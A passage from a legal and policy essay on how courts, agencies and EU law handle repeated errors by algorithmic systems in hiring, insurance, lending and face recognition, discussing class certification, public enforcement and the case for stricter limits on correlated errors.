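The third is retraining, since a model that keeps learning from new data is not a fixed policy. But Gurrea and Suarez's example partly weakens their conclusion. In it, an algorithm learns from past data that a company often hires people under 40, recommends more of them, and then learns from the resulting hires to recommend still more. The size of the bias changes from month to month, but it always favors people under 40. A court could reasonably treat that as one practice with growing effects and consider the dates only when it calculates losses.

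Gurrea and Suarez say that whether an AI system imposes a common policy is an empirical question, and they concede that economists can investigate a model more directly than they can a group of managers. An expert with access to the model can invent pairs of applicant profiles that differ only in age and compare the recommendations. Kim and Eisler call this advantage replicability.

Such a test could also address customisation if an expert ran the same pairs of profiles through 50 employers' versions. If the older applicant did worse in 48 of them, the differences between versions would hardly matter. An even split would support the defendants' claim that there is no common effect. Gurrea and Suarez warn that constant retraining may make it impossible to reconstruct the version that produced a given recommendation, and that companies may resist disclosing their algorithms. The test also measures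 only what the model recommends, so it does not rebut the defendants' first reason where recruiters make up their own minds.

### Who can recover for an error

Even when software treats everyone identically and wrongly, some people may be unable to recover damages. The leading case is TransUnion v. Ramirez, which the Supreme Court decided in 2021. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, sold a product that checked consumers against a US government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom American businesses generally may not deal. The product compared only first and last names, so it flagged people who merely shared a name with someone on the list. Sergio Ramirez learned he had been flagged when a car dealer refused to sell him a car.

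The class had 8,185 members, all with the same misleading alert in their files. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the period the case covered. The Court held, by five votes to four, that only those 1,853 had suffered the concrete injury needed for standing to seek damages over the alerts. It compared the alerts in the other 6,332 files to a defamatory letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. The Court said that a risk of future harm might justify an injunction but could not by itself support damages. The plaintiffs argued that TransUnion had probably sent out many of the remaining reports at other times. The Court found that inference too weak, because the plaintiffs had to prove at trial that particular reports had gone out.

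This precedent is awkward for the opt-in plaintiffs suing Workday. An 87% chance that some feature scored a person resembles the inference the Court rejected, and a score that no recruiter looked at resembles the letter in the drawer. But if an employer sorted its applicants by score, the scores reached someone who could act on them, and those applicants are more like the 1,853.

Whether a report had gone out was a separate question for each class member, but TransUnion's records showed the answer for all 8,185, so the ruling did not require separate trials. Members whose reports had gone out could still recover together. The Court also left open whether every member must show standing before a judge certifies a class. It agreed to consider a closely related question in Labcorp v. Davis, but dismissed the case in 2025 without deciding it. A judge may therefore be able to certify a large class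 and remove uninjured members later, at least in courts that allow it.

The problem arose with an algorithm in the health insurance case Kisting-Leung v. Cigna. The complaint cites ProPublica's reporting that Cigna's PxDx program denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, and that the company's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* (2025) reports that on March 31, 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let much of the case go ahead but held that three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing on some counts. Cigna said that PxDx had not handled those three plaintiffs' claims, and they could not show otherwise.

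Cigna could make that argument because, by its account, it notifies the doctor and the patient whenever it uses PxDx. The defence lawyer Henry Norwood observed that these notices could also help a future plaintiff prove that the company used the program. If the notices were complete, patients could be sorted by checking a list, much as in the TransUnion case. UnitedHealth's nH Predict had no equally clear disclosure, which leaves more room for dispute about whose care it affected. A rule that makes plaintiffs prove an algorithm handled their file can thus reward a company for keeping poor records or none, unless the judge accepts other evidence.

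As of late August 2026, the court had not decided whether the Cigna case could proceed as a class action. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker lists an order of dismissal on August 13, but this evidently did not end the suit. On August 24, Cigna and two named plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the lawyers were sharing witness interviews with Snyder v. Cigna, a Connecticut class action about the same program. The existing schedule required both sides to finish their certification briefs by February 24, 2027. The parties asked to have the plaintiffs' opening brief due on October 29, Cigna's opposition on January 11, 2027, and the plaintiffs' reply on March 15. On either schedule, a ruling on class certification is unlikely before spring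 2027.

### One formula and thousands of cars

Federal appeals courts have not yet decided whether a large AI hiring or health insurance class can win damages, but they have repeatedly considered a similar question in car insurance. When a damaged car would cost more to repair than to replace, the insurer treats it as a total loss and pays the owner its actual cash value, roughly its market price just before the accident. Insurers commonly estimate this with a vendor's software. According to HSF Kramer (2026), State Farm used Audatex, which finds similar cars for sale and subtracts a "typical negotiation adjustment", on the theory that buyers usually pay less than the advertised price. *Seventh Circuit reverses Progressive class action on auto claim payouts* (Sellers, 2025) describes Progressive's version, the "projected sold adjustment", as part of a system that Mitchell International built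 with J.D. Power. This adjustment applies only where the comparable cars have list prices but no sale prices.

These formulas need not involve AI, but they raise a legal problem close to the one in Workday. A single vendor's method lowers results for thousands of people who say it has no sound basis, and each of them has individual circumstances the method may have missed.

Suppose the comparable cars are advertised at $20,000 and the software takes off 5%, so the insurer pays each owner $19,000. One owner had recently replaced the transmission, which made the car worth $20,500, so that owner is $1,500 short. Another owner's car had rust that the software did not record and was worth $18,500, so that owner received $500 too much, even though the same unjustified deduction applied to both cars. If a court ordered the insurer to refund the deduction to everyone, the first owner would still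 be $500 short and the second would have $1,500 more than the policy promised.

That difficulty decided *Clippinger v. State Farm Auto. Ins. Co.*, which the full Sixth Circuit ruled on in April 24, 2026. Jessica Clippinger sued on behalf of about 90,000 Tennessee policyholders (Bongat, 2026, *State Farm beats 90,000-member class action over total-loss car valuations*). The trial judge had certified the class and proposed to calculate everyone's damages by refunding the negotiation adjustment. A three-judge appeals panel had agreed with him in October 2025, with one dissent. The full court reversed, ten to seven. It held that State Farm had a "substantive right" to show that it paid a particular owner fair value despite the adjustment, and that Rule 23, as a rule of procedure, could not take that right away. The court reasoned that once State Farm brought evidence about each car, individual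 questions would predominate.

LexBlog's *Sixth Circuit Sitting En Banc Rejects Class Certification* (2026) highlights the court's test, which was to imagine how a class member's case would go if that person sued alone. The owner would argue that the deduction was unjustified. State Farm would point to the car's mileage, repairs, wear and local prices, and a jury would decide what the car had been worth. A class action has to allow the same defence.

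The Sixth Circuit's decision agreed with those of the appeals courts in five other regions. In an early case, Lara v. First National Insurance (2022), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, considered a deduction for condition, based on the assumption that dealers' cars are in better shape than the average private car. The court reasoned that an owner who had received the car's true value was not injured, however the insurer had calculated it, and that each car would have to be valued to identify the injured owners. The Ninth Circuit applied the same approach to Progressive in Ambrosio in 2025. Judge Michael Daly Hawkins wrote of the projected sold adjustment that, unless something forbids it outright, "its mere existence is not common evidence of liability", according to Bloomberg Government's *Progressive Beats Class Action Bid in Auto Undervaluation Suit* (2025).

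In Jama v. State Farm (2024), the Ninth Circuit rejected one class and revived another. Inside Class Actions' *Third Circuit Overturns Class Certification in Auto Insurance Case* (2025) explains that the court rejected the first because the challenged adjustment did not always lower the valuation, or lower it by a uniform amount. Members of the second class alleged that state law prohibited the deduction for negotiation. If the law forbids a deduction, the insurer owes everyone the amount deducted, whatever their car was worth. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, distinguished this second class when it overturned the certification of a class against Progressive in 2025. The Progressive plaintiffs had brought a contract claim, so they had to prove that the insurer had paid them less than it promised.

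| Case | Deduction | What the owners had to prove | Could the class go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lara (2022) | Condition | Payment below the car's value | No |
| Jama (2024), first class | Condition | Payment below the car's value | No |
| Jama (2024), second class | Negotiation | Use of a deduction that state law forbids | Yes |
| Schroeder (2025) | Negotiation | Payment below the car's value | No |
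| Ambrosio (2025) | Negotiation | Payment below the car's value | No |
| Clippinger (2026) | Negotiation | Payment below the car's value | No |

Much the same deduction for negotiation appears in the class that went ahead and in three that did not, so the uniformity of the formula does not explain these outcomes. They depended on whether the insurer owed its customers a lawful method or a fair result. A shared method is enough to prove a breach when the law or the contract regulates the method, but when the insurer promised a fair result, each customer has to show that theirs was unfair.

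The owners in Schroeder, an Indiana case, argued that Progressive had a duty to calculate actual cash value by a particular method, as well as to pay it (Illinois State Bar Association, *Schroeder v. Progressive Paloverde Insurance Co*, 2025). The trial judge certified the class, but the Seventh Circuit reversed. Courts are evidently reluctant to find that an insurer promised a particular method unless a policy or statute clearly says so.

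Seven judges dissented in Clippinger and one in Ambrosio, and several trial judges had certified classes before appeals courts stopped them. The owners have a good argument that State Farm was inconsistent. It paid claims using a formula, then asked for the right to defend each payment with facts the formula had ignored, while the owners accepted the rest of its valuation and challenged only one line. An insurer might also not want 90,000 disputes over individual cars. The majority's answer is that the owner with the rusty car is still not entitled to a refund, and a class action cannot create a right to money that the policy does not give.

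In AI cases, this distinction favours the patients suing UnitedHealth and Cigna over a promise that clinicians would decide, because that promise concerns method. The court would still have to accept a common measure of loss. The distinction helps a patient much less if they say only that the algorithm got the medical answer wrong.

Hiring claims fall in between. Disparate impact law concerns the method of hiring, so a single finding could establish that the software's use was unlawful for everyone. But a court in a total-loss case can add back the deduction shown in the valuation report, whereas a judge in a hiring case would have to consider the vacancy, the competing candidates and the recruiter to find out who would have been hired. The total-loss cases are therefore a more serious threat to the Mobley applicants' claims for lost pay than to a request for an order that Workday change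 its software. An injunction class does not have to show predominance, the requirement that decided Clippinger.

### Answering individual questions with a second model

If individual questions block a class action because they take too long to answer, answering them faster might remove the obstacle. In *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions* (2022), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes doing this with machine learning. A jury would decide the individual questions for a representative sample of the class. Engineers would then train an algorithm to imitate the jury, using the jury's answers and the evidence behind each one. The algorithm would decide the same questions for the rest of the class, so the trial could concentrate on the questions all members share.

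In Dukes, the Supreme Court rejected an earlier attempt to save time by sampling, which it called "Trial by Formula". Under that plan, the court would have determined back pay for some of the women and applied the average to all of them, with a discount for invalid claims. If 60% of the sampled claims were valid and worth $10,000 on average, every woman would have received $6,000. That would have been too little for most women with a valid claim and too much for everyone without one. Salib argues that this inaccuracy was the Court's real objection. He points out that the Court has continued to accept some statistical evidence where it thought the evidence gave accurate answers about individuals. In his view, an algorithm could meet that standard if it used each woman's own file and awarded one $10,000 and another nothing.

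Salib also proposes a weaker version, in which the algorithm's answer is only a presumption that either side can challenge. Critics fear bias, but he replies that the normal safeguards of a trial would apply to the evidence and the sample verdicts, so an algorithm trained on them should be no more biased than the jury. Critics also object that nobody can inspect the algorithm's reasoning, and he answers that jurors' reasons are hidden too.

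The proposal would work best where every member's file contains the relevant facts and the only problem is the number of files. A car valuation might qualify if the insurer holds photographs and repair records, though an algorithm could not detect rust that nobody recorded. If Workday's description of the evidence is right, the proposal would fail for its opt-in plaintiffs, because no algorithm can infer from a file without ages or scores whether the software treated an older person worse. The proposal would also not help people whose contracts require private arbitration instead of a lawsuit.

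Accuracy is harder to establish than Salib suggests, because the jury would have to try many claims to supply separate training and test sets. Suppose the algorithm matches the jury on 95 of 100 test claims. Its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%, which in a class of 90,000 would mean roughly 2,000 to 10,000 wrong answers. The errors would also be systematic, since an algorithm that misjudges rusty cars will misjudge all of them. The court would then be correcting one model's repeated errors with another model that makes its own. A different jury might also have decided the sample differently, and the algorithm would extend the first jury's peculiarities to the whole class.

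Clippinger, decided four years after Salib's article, adds a legal difficulty. If a defendant has a right to present its own evidence about each class member, an accurate prediction of what a jury would say may not be an adequate substitute. The weaker version respects that right by allowing challenges, but it works only if the parties make few of them. A company with millions of dollars at stake could contest every answer and bring back the individual trials the algorithm was meant to avoid. A judge might discourage this by making the losing side pay for a failed challenge, but that would also deter class members with small claims from correcting the algorithm's mistakes.

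## The case for public enforcement

A government agency can sue over a repeated error without first showing that the people hurt by it belong in one case. The Supreme Court held in General Telephone v. EEOC (1980) that the EEOC may seek relief for a whole group of workers without meeting the requirements of Rule 23, because it acts for the public as well as for the victims. The EEOC therefore does not have to show predominance, the requirement that the 90,000 State Farm policyholders failed to meet. In EEOC v. Waffle House (2002), the Court also held that an employee's agreement to use private arbitration does not bind the agency.

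Agencies also have better access to evidence. Derek Mobley had to sue before he could ask for Workday's documents, whereas an agency can demand records while it is still deciding whether to sue. It can then seek an order to change or stop the system, much as a safety regulator can have a faulty car recalled. Such an order suits an AI model well because one change to the model corrects every later decision. To correct a hundred clerks, the benefits office would have to retrain each of them, and the training might not work.

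The obvious weakness of public enforcement is that an agency chooses which cases to pursue. The EEOC's *National Enforcement Plan* (2026) reports that the agency receives an average of over 80,000 formal charges and 250,000 inquiries a year, and acknowledges that the agency cannot give each charge the same attention. If the agency passes over a faulty model, the people affected have to bring their own lawsuits.

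### Proving a standard operating procedure

The pattern-or-practice suit is the government's main tool against repeated intentional wrongs in employment law. Its rules come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Teamsters v. United States* (1977). The government had sued T.I.M.E.-D.C., a nationwide trucking company, for keeping Black and Spanish-surnamed workers out of long-distance driving, which paid better than its local jobs. In March 1971 about 5% of the company's 6,472 employees were Black. If its 1,828 long-distance drivers had matched the workforce, about 89 of them would have been Black. Only eight were, and the company had hired all eight after the litigation began.

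The government had to prove that discrimination was the company's "standard operating procedure". The company argued that statistics alone can never prove this. The Court replied that statistics are as valid as proof in employment cases as in other cases, though an employer can rebut them. It added that the government had more than statistics, since witnesses had described over 40 specific incidents. In one, a personnel officer told a dockworker in Denver that being Chicano was a strike against him.

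A pattern-or-practice trial has two stages. In the first, the government must prove that the policy existed, but not that the policy harmed any particular person. The employer can respond that the government's figures are wrong, or that it made too few decisions for them to mean much. If the government wins this stage, the judge can immediately order the employer to end the policy, keep records of future decisions and report to the court.

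The second stage deals with individuals. The trial judge had found no evidence either way about more than 300 of the trucking company's workers, and the company argued that they should get nothing unless the government proved each case. The Court disagreed, because proof of the policy makes it likely that any given rejection resulted from it. Anyone who applied unsuccessfully while the policy was in force counts as a victim unless the employer shows that it had a lawful reason. People who never applied can also recover, but they must first prove that they would have applied if the company had not discriminated.

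That presumption would be valuable against a model that samples its answers. Of the 6,500 older applicants who went without a recommendation, 500 did so because of a bias that nobody could trace to individuals. An applicant who has to prove her own loss will probably fail. Under the *Teamsters* approach, all 6,500 would initially be presumed victims, and the employer would bear the risk of not knowing who was harmed. Some of the other 6,000 would probably then recover for jobs they were never going to get.

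### When nobody noticed the error

None of this helps unless the discrimination was intentional. The Court allowed judges to infer intent from statistics because a large imbalance is "often a telltale sign of purposeful discrimination". That inference is reasonable when many people make the decisions. T.I.M.E.-D.C. had 51 terminals, and if the managers at each had rejected Black drivers for unrelated, innocent reasons, their decisions would hardly have been so similar. With a single model, one innocent fault can produce the same pattern, because a variable that tracks race pushes every decision in the same direction. A disparity that would be strong evidence of intent across 51 terminals might therefore result only from a failure to test the software.

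Cases are easy when a person wrote the discrimination into the program. iTutorGroup hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC (2023), the company programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. HR Dive reports that one of them exposed the rule by applying twice. The software rejected her at once when she gave her real birth date, but she was offered an interview when she sent the same application about a day later with a more recent date.

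Somebody had to choose the ages 55 and 60, so the EEOC did not have to infer a motive from statistics. iTutorGroup denied the allegations but agreed to pay $365,000, roughly $1,800 for each rejected applicant. It also accepted at least five years of monitoring and promised to interview those applicants if it ever hired in the United States again. News reports often called this the EEOC's first AI case, but Seyfarth notes that the complaint described only a rule about birth dates and did not mention machine learning. A model that had learned to rank recent graduates higher could have rejected the same 200 people without an explicit age rule for the agency to cite.

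An employer that did not know its model was skewed against a group may learn this from an audit or a run of complaints and keep using the model. Whether this amounts to intent depends on why the employer kept using it. In Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979), a constitutional case whose test courts often borrow for employment claims, the Supreme Court held that a decision-maker has a discriminatory purpose only if it acted at least partly because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. An employer that keeps a skewed model because replacing it would be expensive has acted in spite of the harm.

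Notice counts for more if the employer had an equally good alternative. Suppose a vendor offers a new version with the same accuracy at the same price, and tests show that it reduces a five-point gap between two groups to one point. If the employer declines without giving a reason, people may suspect that it wanted the gap. In 1975 the Supreme Court treated such a refusal as evidence of pretext, and the present Justice Department accepts that inference even though it is hostile to disparate impact. But most alternatives cost more or are slightly less accurate, so an employer can usually offer an innocent reason for declining.

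Notice also comes too late for many people. If a company screens 12,000 applicants evenly over a year and sees the audit after nine months, 9,000 applied before anyone could have formed an intent. Those applicants would need a different claim, which in employment is usually disparate impact.

### What federal agencies have given up

Federal agencies no longer want to bring that claim. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing them to give disparate impact cases the lowest priority. The EEOC went further in its plan of June 4, 2026, saying it will eliminate the theory from its investigations "to the maximum degree possible" and will neither start nor continue lawsuits that rely on it. The agency cites its limited resources and its view that intentional discrimination is inherently worse. It still gives priority to pattern-or-practice cases. In a budget request quoted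 in Berkshire Associates' *EEOC Issues New National Enforcement Plan*, the agency says it expects these cases to need expert witnesses and "large-scale selection data".

The EEOC can therefore still investigate a hiring model, but it has set aside the legal theory that best fits an unintended error. The plan's targets include corporate diversity programmes and candidate evaluations that take protected characteristics into account. A vendor that added points for members of an underrepresented group would be an obvious target, but a vendor whose model accidentally lowered that group's scores would not.

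Five days after the plan came out, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) declared the EEOC's long-standing guidelines on the subject unconstitutional. The office, which advises the executive branch on the law, argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid it, and that the government may not push them into this. It would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination, and sets three limits on it:

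- An employer has to show only that a practice is a rational or helpful way of serving a valid business purpose, and selection procedures such as aptitude tests count as job-related unless someone proves otherwise.
- The claimant must prove that the particular practice caused the disparity.
- The claimant must identify an alternative that causes less disparity and serves the employer equally well, including on cost.

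The second and third limits might hinder claimants less in AI cases than in others, because an expert can rerun and retrain a model. The first limit is more serious, because almost any score that compares an applicant's skills with a job posting is a rational way to choose people.

Employers could also find the opinion hard to follow. Under it, refusing an equally good alternative is a sign of intent to discriminate, but a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. An employer may therefore be at risk whether it retrains its model to close a racial gap or refuses to. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the opinion complicates the decision whether to keep testing for unintended bias. If employers stop testing, fewer will receive the notice of bias that could later prove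 intent.

The opinion binds only the EEOC, which had asked for it, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Title VII is unchanged and private plaintiffs can still sue, as Zheliabovskii (2026) explains in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. The EEOC acted quickly, rescinding two documents that were nearly 40 years old on June 30, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). Courts may or may not find the opinion's reasoning persuasive. It threatens Mobley's age claim less than his race claim, because the Constitution restricts official decisions based on age much less than those based on race.

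Private plaintiffs are losing a powerful ally in the EEOC, and perhaps some evidence. Employment Law Worldview reports that the agency has shrunk by about 10% since the start of President Trump's second term and is rolling back a workforce survey, dating from 1966, in which employers report the demographics of their staff. A sudden change in those demographics can be an early clue to discrimination, although the survey does not show how a model scored anyone. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, dissented from the plan, calling it a "dramatic shift" that would harm the agency's ability to serve workers.

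State and local agencies can still bring disparate impact claims, as Colosimo notes in *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan*. Protection from an unintended error now depends more on where people live and whether their state has an agency with the staff to study a model. A vendor that sells one product nationwide may have to meet the strictest state's rules, but it has no obligation to compensate people elsewhere.

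### Rite Aid and the woman or man in 130 stores

Consumer protection law avoids the problem of intent and is not confined to protected groups. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used it against the drugstore chain Rite Aid, which ran face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. Staff uploaded pictures of people they believed had stolen or caused trouble, and the company told them to "push for as many enrollments as possible". The list grew to tens of thousands of people, many of them shown in blurred stills from security cameras or snapshots from employees' phones. When a camera matched a customer to a picture, employees got a phone alert. For most entries, the company told employees to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

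The FTC's complaint shows how a single bad record can trigger alerts across the country. Over five days, the system produced more than 900 alerts for one picture in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle, the FTC says. In May 2020 staff in the Bronx uploaded another picture, which set off over 1,000 alerts in the following months, nearly 5% of the system's total. About 99% of them came from the Los Angeles area. Each false match could involve a different customer, who had no reason to suspect that there were others.

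The FTC could prove its case without knowing how often the system was wrong. Nobody can visit 130 stores across the country in five days, so most of those alerts had to be false whoever the customers were. The agency otherwise relied on what Rite Aid had failed to do. The company never asked either of its two vendors whether they had tested the software for accuracy, even though the first vendor's contract expressly disclaimed any promise of accuracy. Rite Aid did not enforce its own rules on picture quality, kept no proper record of false alerts, and went on telling employees to act on matches after it knew about the problem. The FTC also alleged that false alerts were more likely at stores in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group than in areas where white residents were. This disparity made the harm worse, but the unfairness claim did not depend on it.

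A class action by the same customers would have had to establish who was falsely flagged and what employees then did. Some shoppers left without noticing anything, while employees searched others or accused them in front of their children. The missing records would have made it hard to tell these shoppers apart, just as insurance patients cannot prove that an algorithm handled their claims. The FTC's case, by contrast, treated the missing records as part of the offence.

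In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to a settlement, subject to approval by two courts because the company was bankrupt. The settlement bars Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years and requires it to delete the pictures and any algorithms built from them. Before the company uses another automatic system that identifies people by their bodies or behaviour, it must have proof that the system is accurate. It must also tell people when it adds them to a database or acts against them, and shut the system down if it has reason to think errors are putting customers at risk. The FTC's announcements mention no payment to the people whom employees had wrongly accused.

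Rite Aid replied that its use of the technology had been a pilot in a limited number of stores and had stopped before the investigation began, according to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*. If so, the false alerts had ended before the order, and its practical effect was to limit Rite Aid's future use of the technology and show other companies what the FTC regards as reasonable care.

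### Earnest and the school's default rate

Massachusetts reached a comparable settlement with Earnest, an online student lender. The Attorney General's Office summarises the settlement in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) and sets out the allegations in its *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denies the allegations and did not admit to breaking any law.

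Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the "cohort default rate", the average rate at which borrowers from a particular college fail to repay. An applicant with a good income and a clean record could therefore lose points because other borrowers from the same college had defaulted. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms. Earnest's staff made the error when they chose the variables and their weights, and the model applied it to every applicant.

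SouthEast Bank used the same statistic as Earnest. Early in 2025, before federal policy changed, the Justice Department sued the bank over a refinancing programme that until April 2021 accepted only graduates of colleges below a set default rate. The programme opened in December 2015, so for nearly two years a graduate of a college with a high default rate could have met the same obstacle at both lenders, even though the two shared no model.

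The state's other allegations involve both software and employees. Until June 2023, an automatic rule rejected anyone without at least a green card before Earnest had looked at their ability to repay. Until 2018, loan officers could override the model without recording why. A loan officer might give better terms to an applicant with a job at a top law firm, and some applicants with similar finances got different results. When Earnest turned people down, its system sometimes could not produce the true reason, so employees picked another from a menu. An applicant given the wrong reason may spend months fixing something that had not caused the rejection.

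A private class would have struggled to combine all this. The overrides resemble the discretion of Wal-Mart's managers, which raised no question with a common answer for the whole class. The attorney general could instead treat the lack of any policy on overrides as itself an unfair practice. The office also faulted Earnest for deploying its models without testing them for disparate impact, and for designing a later model, at least in part, to replicate the earlier decisions, which could have turned inconsistent human judgments into errors that the model repeated consistently.

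Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to drop both the default rate and the immigration rule. It must test its lending models for discrimination every year, and again after events such as an update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must also keep an inventory of each model's training data, settings, test results and dates of use. For each application, it must record the model's inputs and outputs and how the company used the result, and keep records of these decisions for four years.

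These record-keeping duties may matter more than the money. They would let an expert establish which version of the model assessed an applicant, which private plaintiffs may be unable to do. The $2.5 million goes to the state, and the attorney general alone decides whether any of it reaches borrowers. Because the case settled, no court examined the state's statistics or decided whether failing to test a model is unfair in itself.

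### Penalties that grow with volume

Penalties that can grow with each use of a model help explain why a company might settle. In the Earnest document, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest broke the law "each time" it used the default rate to assess an applicant. Massachusetts courts can impose up to $5,000 for each violation of the state's consumer protection law that a company knew or should have known about. If the model had used the variable on 10,000 applications, the maximum penalty for that one scorecard entry would have been $50 million. The actual settlement of $2.5 million equals the maximum for 500 violations.

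The total penalty depends on what counts as one violation. Suppose a lender uses an unlawful variable for two years, and it changes the result for 300 of 10,000 applicants. At up to $5,000 per violation, the maximum is $5,000 if the violation is the decision to adopt the variable, $1.5 million if it is each changed result, and about $3.7 million if it is each day of use. The unit varies by statute, and New York City's hiring law counts by the day. Judges can also award less than the maximum, so the amount a company actually pays may be lower than these figures.

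The same multiplication applies in principle to human decisions. A hundred loan officers who each broke the law a hundred times would also commit 10,000 violations. But an agency would have to gather evidence against the officers one by one, whereas proof that the model used the variable covers every application it handled. A company that automates therefore faces more of the liability that it always had in theory. Private suits with fixed statutory damages work similarly.

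The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, but it can seek penalties for breaking an existing order. An order like Rite Aid's therefore makes the next violation much more expensive than the first.

### The European routes

European law often relies on approved consumer organisations to sue, limits the kinds of harm for which a software maker is strictly liable, and leaves most checks on high-risk AI to public authorities.

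The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, lets approved organisations and public bodies sue a business on behalf of consumers. To get an order stopping a practice, they do not have to prove that any individual lost money or that the business acted intentionally or negligently, so an unnoticed model error is no harder to stop than a deliberate one. They can also seek compensation, and each country decides how consumers join. Germany requires them to register, while the Netherlands generally includes its residents unless they opt out. The directive covers only breaches of listed EU laws, including the data protection rules and the AI Act. It also protects people only as consumers, so it can help a borrower whom a lender's model wrongly refused, but not a job applicant or someone claiming state benefits. Job applicants must rely instead on the EU's equality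 directives, which prohibit indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, even when it is unintentional.

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that run on a remote server. An injured person has to prove that a defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect when the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

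In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that if a production series of pacemakers or implanted defibrillators had shown a potential fault, every device in the series could count as defective without proof that the particular device was. The new directive's preamble endorses this approach for products such as life-sustaining medical devices. Copies of one version of a program are more alike than any two pacemakers, so the same reasoning should apply to medical software. The new directive also removes countries' option to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect. The previous directive allowed such caps if they were at least €70 million, which protected producers when one fault hurt many people.

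The directive's main limit is that it covers only death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. According to its preamble, purely financial loss and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. Patients injured because dosing software misreads children's weights can use the directive, but the claimants with irregular payslips and the applicants whom Workday's software allegedly scored too low could not. The European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made fault easier to prove in some of those cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

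The AI Act is meant to catch such errors earlier. It classes most systems used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk, and requires their makers to manage risks, keep logs and correct or withdraw a system that does not comply. National authorities can order a correction or take a system off the market. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The number of people affected helps determine the fine, but the fine is not charged per person. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined at most €60 million for a breach, whether the fault affected a thousand people or a million.

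Those duties were due to begin in August 2026 for systems in these areas. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The delay also weakens the other two routes, because a consumer organisation cannot sue over a duty that does not yet apply, and an injured person cannot yet cite a breach of it to have a court presume that the software was defective.

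## The case that errors made together need stricter limits

Lawsuits and penalties mostly deal with errors that have already happened. Before a system is deployed, regulators could also consider whether its errors are likely to occur together. If so, the system may deserve a stricter limit than one that makes the same number of errors on separate occasions. Several arguments support this view, but they depend on different assumptions, and some apply only to certain kinds of decision.

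### Ten employers and one applicant

Suppose a qualified woman applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of qualified people. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten use one model that gives her the same score every time, the chance is 20%. She would receive two wrongful rejections on average in either case, so an audit of error rates alone would find no difference.

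This matters even if the employers only partly share a model. If the correlation between their errors is 0.1, and the chance of error follows the same kind of beta distribution across applicants as in the benefits office example, all ten reject her about once in 6,000 cases. If the correlation is 0.5, all ten reject her in 3.4% of cases.

The same numbers also support using a shared model. With independent errors, at least one of the ten employers wrongly rejects about 89% of qualified applicants, compared with 20% under the shared model. So the example counts against sharing only if the tenth rejection does much more damage than the first. It does for someone who needs one job, because nine rejections and an offer still leave her employed, but not for a driver whom a camera system wrongly fines, since each fine costs about the same.

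The example also assumes a fixed pass mark rather than a fixed number of jobs, so the 20% does not measure extra unemployment. Hedden and Raghavan extend their reply about fixed places to lending, arguing that creditors have roughly a set amount to lend, but they leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

### When an arbitrary rule becomes a wrong

Even if the number of jobs is fixed, it may be wrong for the same person to lose every time. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) begin with a single employer that has an arbitrary rule, meaning one that serves the employer's own aims badly, such as interviewing only people who wear purple shoelaces. An applicant who complained about the rule would in effect be claiming that the employer owes it to her to pursue its own interests well, and Creel and Hellman see no basis for that duty. They make exceptions for employers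 that break a promise about their criteria or discriminate by race or sex, and for criminal justice, where people have a separate claim to accurate decisions.

Machine learning can produce arbitrary rules by accident. If the few graduates of Williams College in a model's training data happened to be poor employees, the model may mark down every later applicant from Williams. Those graduates can apply elsewhere if only one employer uses the model, but if most employers use it, they are shut out of a whole field of work. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale limits a person's life enough to need a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none because it doesn't help the employers. Even a rule that helps employers may be unjustified if it excludes people widely enough. How serious the wrong is depends on how much of the field is closed and how important the opportunity is.

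Their main remedy is to spread the errors out. Several models are often about equally accurate but wrong about different people. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and one model misses Juan and another misses Alice. An employer that picks between the two models at random for each decision gives both Juan and Alice a chance.

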